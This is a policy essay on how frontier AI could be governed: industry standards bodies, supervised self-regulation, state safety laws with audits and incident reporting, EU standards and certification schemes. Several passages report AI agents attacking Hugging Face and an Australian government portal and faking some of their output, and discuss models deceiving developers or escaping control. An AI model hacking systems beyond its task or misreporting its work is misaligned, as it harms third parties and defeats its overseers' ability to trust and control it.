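The effort to secure federal oversight then stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear how closely the draft followed Bessent's plan. An executive order could not have copied FINRA in full anyway, because a president generally needs a statute to make private companies join and obey a regulator.

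The three companies had meanwhile been preparing their own body. The Hong Kong news item *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (etnet, 2026) reports that their working group had met several times since July. It adds that Altman favoured a federal framework but thought the main laboratories had to set up a standards body even without the US government's support. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

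On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan writes that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but that nobody had specified its enforcement powers.

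The companies had not decided whether the Authority would test models or only write standards, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a second-hand account of The Information's story in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it. While still an adviser, Krishnan had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US drug regulator. No launch had been publicly announced by early December 2026.

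### What a statute would change

A private Standards Authority would have authority over its three founders only as far as they had promised to follow it, and none over Meta, xAI or anyone else who had not joined.

It would also struggle to punish a founder, which could resign. In the earlier example of an early release worth €500 million, a developer whose membership was worth €200 million would release the model even if it were certain to be caught. If a statute let the body keep the model off the US market for six months, costing the developer €3 billion, resigning would no longer help. The developer would do better to wait if the chance of a suspension were above one in six.

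Private bodies can sometimes make membership valuable without a statute. The New York Stock Exchange was able to discipline its members for more than a century before 1934 because a broker who lost his seat lost access to the trading floor. The Standards Authority would not control access to a market in this way, but AI developers' customers might give them a similar reason to join. If banks, insurers and cloud companies accepted only models approved by the Authority's certified auditors, a developer outside the scheme would lose a lot of business. The White House Accord could add to the demand for these auditors, since its signatories need external auditors and it does not specify who qualifies. But the same customers may want the newest model before it is approved, and any of them can make an exception.

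| Condition | FINRA | AI body without a statute | AI body with a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly every US brokerage firm | Its founders and any company that joins | Every developer above the threshold that sells in the United States |
| Access to information | A right to members' records and testimony | Whatever members agree to show | Models before release; training and internal use only if Congress includes them |
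| Power to stop | It can suspend or expel a firm, subject to review | Only what members grant by contract | It could refuse a release, subject to review |
| Sanctions | Fines, expulsion and bans on individuals | Bad publicity and loss of membership | Fines and exclusion from the US market |
| Independence | Industry money, but a public majority on the board and SEC supervision | Industry money and no public supervisor | Industry money under a public supervisor |
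| Legitimacy | A grant from Congress, with published rules and appeals | The members' consent and the staff's expertise | A grant from Congress, with whatever public procedures it requires |

### The case for supervised self-regulation

Thomas, a Harvard law student, made a detailed case for the statutory version in April 2026, before the G7 summit. Under the proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above set thresholds for computing, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The agency would recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO and have the final say over its rules and penalties.

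In his example, a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself.

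The main attraction is that a careful company would no longer lose customers to a careless American rival, because both would have to follow the same rule. Thomas adds that industry fees could pay for experts who would not work for a government salary, and that the SRO could update a test without waiting for Congress. A statute could also let competitors agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

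These are good reasons to prefer a supervised SRO to the companies' existing promises. They are weaker reasons to expect it to work as well as FINRA, because an AI examiner has a harder job. FINRA's staff can compare what a broker did with a written rule, while an AI examiner has to predict what a model will do in situations that no test covered. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that there is no settled science for such assessments, and that a certificate can become outdated when the system changes.

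They raise four other design questions. Company funding could compromise the body's independence. Its findings might be national security secrets, and its access to every laboratory's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Foreign governments and the public might not accept an American, industry-funded body as legitimate. The body would also need guaranteed access to models and scarce experts to test them. A statute could guarantee the access, but it could not by itself produce the experts or a reliable test.

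### Public power in private hands

The US Constitution limits how much coercive power Congress can give a private organisation. Frazier explains that courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate when a public agency keeps control. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so an AI body would face similar legal challenges.

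Frazier thinks a private body without close supervision may exercise public power unlawfully, but that close supervision would bring back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He wants Congress to divide the work among several specialised evaluators, each answering to an agency that knows the field. For example, an evaluator for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write and run the tests. An agency would decide whether to suspend a model or exclude a company, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect.

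The division would make each body easier to supervise, but developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. Frazier acknowledges this risk and wants a common federal minimum to prevent it. Several bodies would also need access to the same unreleased model, which would give spies more places to steal it from.

How much the delay matters depends on whether the model is available during the appeal. If a developer may release a model unless the regulator stops it, the model stays in use during a slow appeal, and an open-weight model may spread too widely to be recalled. Hassabis's compulsory version would require approval before release, so the model would stay unreleased until the appeal was decided. That version would therefore fit the constitutional limits with less risk to the public. The delay would burden the developer instead, and Frazier proposes fixed deadlines to limit it.

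### Amodei's aviation-style agency

TechCentral reports that Amodei, in a June essay, proposed a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. A similar AI agency would avoid the problem of giving coercive power to a private body, and developers would not choose its leaders. It would still need the developers' help, as the FAA needed Boeing's with the 737 MAX.

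The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in October gives the government a narrower power than the aviation comparison suggests. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by registered evaluators, who would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

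Under this bill, the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a model, whereas an aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before its plane can fly. No other federal agency could suspend a model. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would presumably have had to go to a judge before forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. That would have protected the company from an arbitrary order, but it would also have slowed the government's response if the danger had been real.

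Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers might pay the evaluators, which would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI found the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

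Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, would go much further than Amodei or Hassabis. Under the framework she released in October, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company" and that she had not introduced it as a bill. The framework shows that Congress could require AI companies to get permission to operate from a public authority, without using an SRO.

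### Capture by the companies

An industry that pays for its regulator may come to control it, a problem known as capture. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded AI evaluator with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but Nguyen et al. warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

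FINRA's predecessor failed in this way. In 1994 two economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept a wide gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell. The dealers pocketed the difference, and their self-regulator had not stopped them. Thomas notes that the SEC afterwards required more diverse governing boards, with seats for the public. The economists could find this pattern because share prices were public, but outsiders have no comparable record of what happens in AI laboratories.

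Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture. He argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would replace some of this with a formal, public process. Examiners at both the SEC and FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, which supports Thomas's first point. His second point depends on a statute, because Congress can require an SRO to publish its proposals and hear objections, whereas the founders of a Standards Authority without government oversight would decide how open it was.

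The small number of companies makes the problem worse. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, each with a seat on the board, and a few of them would probably supply most of the money. He proposes strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and have the companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the people who define what counts as safe. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, though those people would still need information that only the companies have.

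### Barriers for smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. Leading companies could write a test that suits their own models or requires a large compliance department. Staff on loan to the self-regulator might also learn what a smaller rival was about to release.

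The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, and Thomas argues that compliance would cost little compared with the billions spent on a frontier model. In July, however, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that rivalled more expensive American ones, alarmed investors. If developers can reach the frontier more cheaply, compliance will make up a larger share of their costs, which weakens Thomas's argument.

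The choice of threshold therefore matters. Hassabis would base it on what a model can do, which would cover a capable newcomer but also burden it. Thomas's limits include revenue and research spending. Anthropic's June framework, on which its bill is based, would cover a developer of very large models only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Limits like these spare small companies, but a dangerous model built cheaply might escape them. A capability threshold with fees that rise with revenue would cover such a model and still spare small companies much of the cost. Established companies could still write tests that favour themselves, so the supervising agency would have to check the rules for bias.

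### Displacement of public law

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts that self-regulatory organisations (SROs) could play a narrow part in governing AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors but harms the public. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator who wrote the Brookings article, fears that technical standards alone would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". He wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, and he wants them to address how the companies treat competitors and customers as well.

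Wheeler also insists on enforcement. He cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them, and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. In both cases governments or their agencies apply the pressure, so the examples are better evidence for a public role than for self-regulation.

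The companies' own proposals lend some support to the displacement objection. OpenAI's June blueprint would turn parts of several state AI laws into federal law and then prevent states from regulating the same matters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep their powers "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic can answer that its bill would be that strong federal law, but this depends on whether a power to ask a judge for a halt is strong enough.

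Thomas presents the same trade as a political advantage. Companies want one national rule instead of many state laws, safety advocates want enforcement, and an SRO could offer both. The bargain is reasonable if Congress gives the SRO real powers. But if Congress replaced state laws with a voluntary body, the public would lose enforceable rules and get little in return.

The history of financial regulation is somewhat reassuring, because self-regulation did not stop public regulation from expanding. The SEC supervised the exchanges from the start and gained more power over them when they performed badly. But 41 years passed between the 1934 act and the 1975 amendments, and AI developers may give lawmakers less time to correct a mistake. The Standards Authority would also start without an agency like the SEC to supervise it. Congress would have to create that supervision later, and companies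 could oppose it by arguing that they already regulated themselves.

### Chinese developers

FINRA can ignore a broker in Shanghai who does no business with Americans, but an AI regulator cannot ignore foreign developers, because a dangerous model can do damage from anywhere. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to frontier models from any country, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them.

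A US statute could bar American cloud companies from hosting an untested Chinese model and American businesses from selling services based on it, which would give developers that want US customers a reason to take part. A developer that published its weights and earned its money elsewhere would not have that reason, and Americans could still download its model and run it on their own computers. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has released its latest model openly, and its founder, Tang Jie, argues that broad access makes AI more secure.

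The gap also weakens support for regulation in America. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advises President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", in part by pushing for government approval of models. American developers might accept a 30-day review if they lose little ground to China by doing so, but they would be much less willing to accept an order to stop for a year while Chinese developers continued.

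## How can law make technical standards and audits binding?

A statute like the one behind FINRA turns a private body into a permanent regulator. Lawmakers can also leave engineers to write a standard or inspect a model, and attach a legal consequence to the result. They have four main ways to do this:

- order developers to follow a standard;
- presume that a developer obeys the law if it follows a standard;
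- order developers to hire a private auditor;
- protect developers from some lawsuits if they volunteer for certification.

### Statutes that require a standard

The most direct method is for lawmakers to name a standard published by engineers in a statute or regulation and require companies to follow it. A regulator then punishes those that don't. American states and cities have long done this with the National Electrical Code. A private association writes the code, which becomes law only where a government adopts it.

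A similar statute for frontier AI might require developers to use a named method to test whether each new model could help people make biological weapons. Lawmakers would have to choose between requiring a specific edition of the method and requiring whichever edition is newest. A specific edition could stay compulsory long after newer models had made it outdated. If the newest edition always applied, the engineers could change the law by revising the method, which raises the constitutional problem that Frazier describes. An agency could avoid both problems by reviewing and adopting each new edition, but that would take time.

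Since September 2025, a compulsory technical standard in China has specified how services must label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A technical committee on cybersecurity drafted the standard, and the state made it mandatory. But specifying a label is much easier than specifying when a model is safe enough to release.

California, New York and Illinois use a looser method. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar apart from the audits in the Illinois act. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe,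 and how it protects unreleased model weights.

The company writes all these answers itself. The state can penalise it for breaking its own framework, but sets no minimum level of safety the framework must meet. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, criticises the state laws for this reason.

A company can also change its framework, though in Illinois it will have to publish any important change within 30 days and justify it. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of such a framework, the company could still have made the pledge conditional, as it did in February 2026, as long as it published its reasons.

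### Europe's presumption of compliance

The EU uses a less direct method for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Many of these systems could run on a frontier model. The AI Act sets broad duties, for example on data quality and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to standards.

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write a standard.
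2. Experts whom national standards bodies nominate draft the text, and the national bodies vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses the result. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".
4. Regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers.

A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its system meets the law. For the job-applicant software, the company might have to defend its own method of checking for biased data instead of pointing to an accepted one. The presumption therefore saves companies work and reduces their uncertainty, but a regulator can still show that a particular system breaks the law.

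Private bodies write harmonised standards, but unlike ordinary industry standards, these form part of EU law. The EU's highest court ruled so in 2024 and held that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them. If the standards organisations fail to produce an adequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity.

The standards organisations missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards, and companies complained that they could not prepare for their duties without them. The volunteer committees that write the standards have no power to change a statute, but their lateness in effect helped to delay the law's high-risk duties. The EU has since postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

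### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk standards do not cover a frontier developer's duties for the model itself. The AI Act relies on a code of practice for these duties until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

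The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to assess serious risks before release, to use independent external evaluators in many cases, and to report serious incidents. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, and ten days to report a death.

Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories do this. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. These benefits are weaker than the formal presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

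OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Rejecting the code deprives a company of the easiest way to show compliance, but doesn't free it from its obligations as resigning from an ordinary voluntary body would.

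The companies still have a lot of influence over what counts as compliance. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn that developers' wide discretion and the industry's part in writing standards could dilute the limits on AI agents. A company that helps with the drafting can argue for a test it already passes. The Commission judges whether the result is adequate, but it depends on outside experts to know what a better test would look like.

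Illinois has borrowed the same idea for a different purpose. Its emergency management agency will designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements for incident reporting and audits are at least as demanding as those in the state act. A developer can declare that it will follow one of these instead, and the state will treat it as compliant as long as it keeps to that choice. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also breaks the Illinois act. A federal guidance document with no legal force of its own could therefore become enforceable against a developer that chose it.

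### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

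The audits cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Developers of such models with less revenue have to report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but they do not need an auditor.

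The developer chooses the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", which leaves some doubt about whether a consulting firm that earns money by helping clients use the developer's models could be the auditor. The act also does not require developers to change auditors, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

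The auditor has a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The outside evaluators now working at OpenAI have only the access their contracts give them. The developer can still make the auditor read documents on site, forbid copying and limit note-taking. METR's researchers worked under similar restrictions when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, and they struggled to get through the material in time.

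The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Failure to do so can have several consequences.

1. The auditor describes each important deviation, explains the reason for it and recommends improvements.
2. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state's attorney general.
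3. The attorney general can sue if the developer has broken the act, for example by ignoring its own framework.
4. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and an unfavorable audit does not take a model off the market. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the report if it describes the kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the agency can request access to the report, but the act allows redactions in that version too. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure may have to go to court to find out.

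The penalties are small for companies of this size. For the smallest developer covered by the audit rules, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If an early release were worth $500 million, a developer considering only the fine would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught, because C would be far below G. The published report may deter developers more than the fine, since customers and investors would see it. Someone injured by a model might also try to use the report as evidence. The act creates no new right to sue but leaves existing rights in place.

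The Illinois audit is also limited because the auditor mainly checks compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its framework. ARI distinguishes this from adequacy, meaning whether the framework is good enough. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass every year, while one with an ambitious framework might fail.

### California's rules for auditors

California has started by setting rules for AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

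Under SB 813 the state will decide which organisations qualify as verifiers, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The Illinois act has no such provision and leaves developers to judge whether an auditor is competent. But the published summaries of the two Californian laws mention no duty on a frontier developer to hire a verifier and no penalty for failing an assessment.

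The register similarly depends on other laws for its force. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), describes minimum standards for audits that other state statutes call for. Under that version of the bill, the register would matter to frontier developers only once California required them to have an audit. The state could add that requirement quickly because it would already have a list of auditors and rules for them.

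An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to a California Assembly analysis. The commission would have written minimum standards based on existing law and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. It would also have set out how to suspend or remove an auditor. The final act's title no longer mentions the commission.

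### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Audits happen once a year, so lawmakers also need to hear about problems between audits. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns. It is the only one of the three state frontier laws in force as of early December 2026. New York's act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027.

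| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection; general labour law applies | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel |
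| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. In both states, large developers also send officials a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries give the state some information about models that have not been released to customers.

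Illinois's duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Any other harm must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a much greater risk of catastrophe.

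The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face would be a hard case. Nobody reported an injury, so the duty would probably depend on the rule about deception. The agents had faked some of their output, and their test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not show a much greater risk of catastrophe. A state that wants to learn from near misses would need a broader definition.

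Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. Illinois protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. California's list of recipients is much the same, and neither list includes outside evaluators. A safety researcher who warned a manager that the company could no longer monitor its agents might therefore be protected, but would not be protected under these provisions for telling METR the same thing. Evaluators depend on what employees volunteer, so adding accredited auditors and evaluators to the lists would help them more than another clause in their contracts.

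### Dean Ball's proposal for certification

The fourth mechanism offers developers a legal benefit instead of threatening them with a penalty. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one of them. The body would check that it met a higher standard of care than the law normally demands, and in return nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its models. (Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongs such as negligence.)

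Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer for having weak safeguards. A court would ordinarily decide whether the developer had been careless. If the developer had a certificate, the certifier's judgment from before the attack would replace the court's, and the court would dismiss the claim. The hospital could then sue only the criminal, who may have no money.

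Ball would give this work to private bodies partly because he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also thinks nobody yet knows which approach will work, so different bodies should try different ones. His other reason is that a private body could pass safety information between competitors, who might risk an antitrust case if they exchanged it directly.

He would certify the company rather than each model. He argues that a threshold based on a model's characteristics goes out of date because the frontier moves quickly, so the threshold eventually covers smaller companies too. Developers also update their models almost weekly. A certifier of the whole company could examine its research practices and the models it used internally, which a review before release would miss.

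The incentive to get certified depends on how much a developer fears being sued. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance each year that misuse will cost it €10 billion in damages. Protection from liability is worth about €100 million a year to that developer, so it would spend €20 million on extra tests, but it would not delay a release worth €500 million to keep its certificate. Protection would be worth even less if courts rarely held developers responsible for what their users did. Certification might therefore improve testing and security without doing much to slow releases.

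The protection would also leave out some important dangers. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, not a customer misusing its model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. This limit is sensible because it keeps developers responsible for their own actions, but it means certification gives them no extra reason to prevent such accidents.

Competing certifiers need customers, so one with lenient tests might attract more developers than a strict one, which would then have to relax its tests or close. Ball proposes that government authorise and oversee the certifiers, and he includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. A state can withdraw its authorisation from a certifier that ignores breaches. The certifier's clients would presumably lose their protection too, giving developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body.

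That reply depends on the government noticing the leniency before a disaster exposes it. ARI's proposal has a better answer. Federal examiners would do all the checking at first, because ARI thinks no healthy market in independent verification exists yet. If one developed, private verifiers could take over some of the work in three stages:

1. The government examines every developer itself.
2. A developer chooses one accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government also examines the developer.
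3. A developer chooses one verifier for each type of risk, and the government assigns another.

The government would repeat some examinations throughout to compare its findings with the verifiers'. A verifier that went easy on a client would then risk being contradicted by an examiner the client had not chosen. But the government would need many of the scarce experts that private certification was supposed to save it from hiring.

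California considered a version of Ball's bargain. An early draft of SB 813 might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. The published summaries of the final act mention no such protection, and without it developers have less reason to volunteer.

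### The division of work

Each mechanism divides the work differently between technologists and the state. The table separates enacted law from proposals, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Status | What technologists do | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required standard | In force in China for labelling AI content | Draft the text | Makes it compulsory and punishes breaches |
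| Required company framework | In force in California; enacted in New York and Illinois | The company's staff write and apply it | Lists the topics and punishes breaches |
| Presumption of compliance | In EU law, though the high-risk duties have not started | Standards committees draft the text | Accepts or rejects the standard, and can write its own |
| Code of practice | In use in the EU | Independent experts draft it with industry and others | Judges whether it is adequate and enforces the underlying law |
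| Compulsory private audit | Enacted in Illinois, starting in 2028 | Auditors judge compliance | Can sue for penalties but does not choose the auditor |
| Protection for certified developers | Proposed by Ball | Certifiers set and apply the standard | Authorises and oversees certifiers, and limits lawsuits |

Technologists do not decide the penalty in any of these arrangements. They have the most influence where the law describes a duty in general terms and officials lack the knowledge to fill in the details. Developers' employees gain most of that influence under the American state laws, while the European system gives more of it to outsiders.

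### The FRONTIER Act and Australia's plan

A federal law could apply one set of rules to every developer that does business in the United States. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill combines audits of frontier developers, which Illinois also requires, with emergency orders, a power to intervene that Illinois lacks. It had not become law by early December.

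Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge before it could issue an emergency order to stop a model. Under ARI's proposal, officials could halt development, internal use or release at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. Acting before court review suits a model that may be escaping its developer's control, because the court still checks the decision but doesn't delay the first response. ARI's design also makes a mistaken order less harmful to the developer, which would lose a few days instead of the 18 that Anthropic lost over Fable 5.

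In such a system, a private auditor who found an imminent danger could warn officials with the power to act on it, whereas an auditor in Illinois can only write a report.

Deciding how to treat state laws has been a central difficulty for federal proposals, and a November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act changed its terms on this. Companies want one national rule, but states that have already legislated do not want to give up their laws for something weaker. ARI suggests a compromise in which developers that met the federal rules would also satisfy equivalent or weaker state rules, while states could still demand more. Illinois's act already partly provides for this by letting developers comply through a federal law that is at least as strict.

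The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026, and committees would start again. The new Congress would still need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump, who has preferred a voluntary accord. Enactment in 2026 therefore looks very unlikely, though the text may reappear in a later bill.

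Australia announced a plan for a frontier AI regulator on 10 November 2026. Like the British committee's proposal, the plan creates no legal duties until parliament passes a law. An Australian regulator could control access to the Australian market, but, like a British one, it would face the difficulty that most leading developers are in the United States and China.

### How informal practice becomes law

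Technologists can influence the law long before anyone writes a bill. METR's early proposal for safeguards that grow with a model's capabilities had no legal force, but it shaped many companies' policies, and within a few years the idea had entered statutes. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks much like those policies, and the New York and Illinois acts will require the same once their duties take effect. Companies that sign the European code of practice also commit to having a framework.

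The legislators adopted only part of METR's idea. They made developers write down when a model becomes dangerous and what they will do about it, but let each company set its own thresholds. Lawmakers can require a common practice without much argument because the companies already follow it, but laws made this way tend to leave out whatever the companies had not already accepted.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which cannot order developers to do anything, is trying to start this process again. On 12 October 2026 it published a plan, "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". According to AISI (2026), the plan covers the challenges frontier AI organisations face, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how the institute will develop those practices with industry and others.

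Suppose the institute and several developers agreed on a way to stop AI agents from reaching outside computers during tests. That practice could become binding in at least four ways:

- A bank or government department could require it in a contract with a developer.
- A developer could include it in its framework under the Illinois act, which asks how companies use industry-consensus best practices. The state could then penalise the developer for ignoring it.
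- A court could treat it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.
- Parliament could create the regulator that the Commons committee wants, and the regulator could write the practice into its rules.

The second way would give a British document legal force over an American company without any British legislation. It would still depend on the company choosing to adopt the practice and not rewriting its framework later. Only the last way would apply to a developer that had refused to cooperate from the start, provided it wanted to sell in Britain.

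The government has not promised to take that step. On the day the institute published its plan, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. The changes include measures for identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that any duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, which would be the victims of an incident, and not on the company whose model caused it.

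## Could an international technical body bind rival states?

On 13 October 2026, the day after the British announcements, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI models that can hack. One country's laws offer limited protection against another country's developers. For example, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal.

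### The scientists' letter

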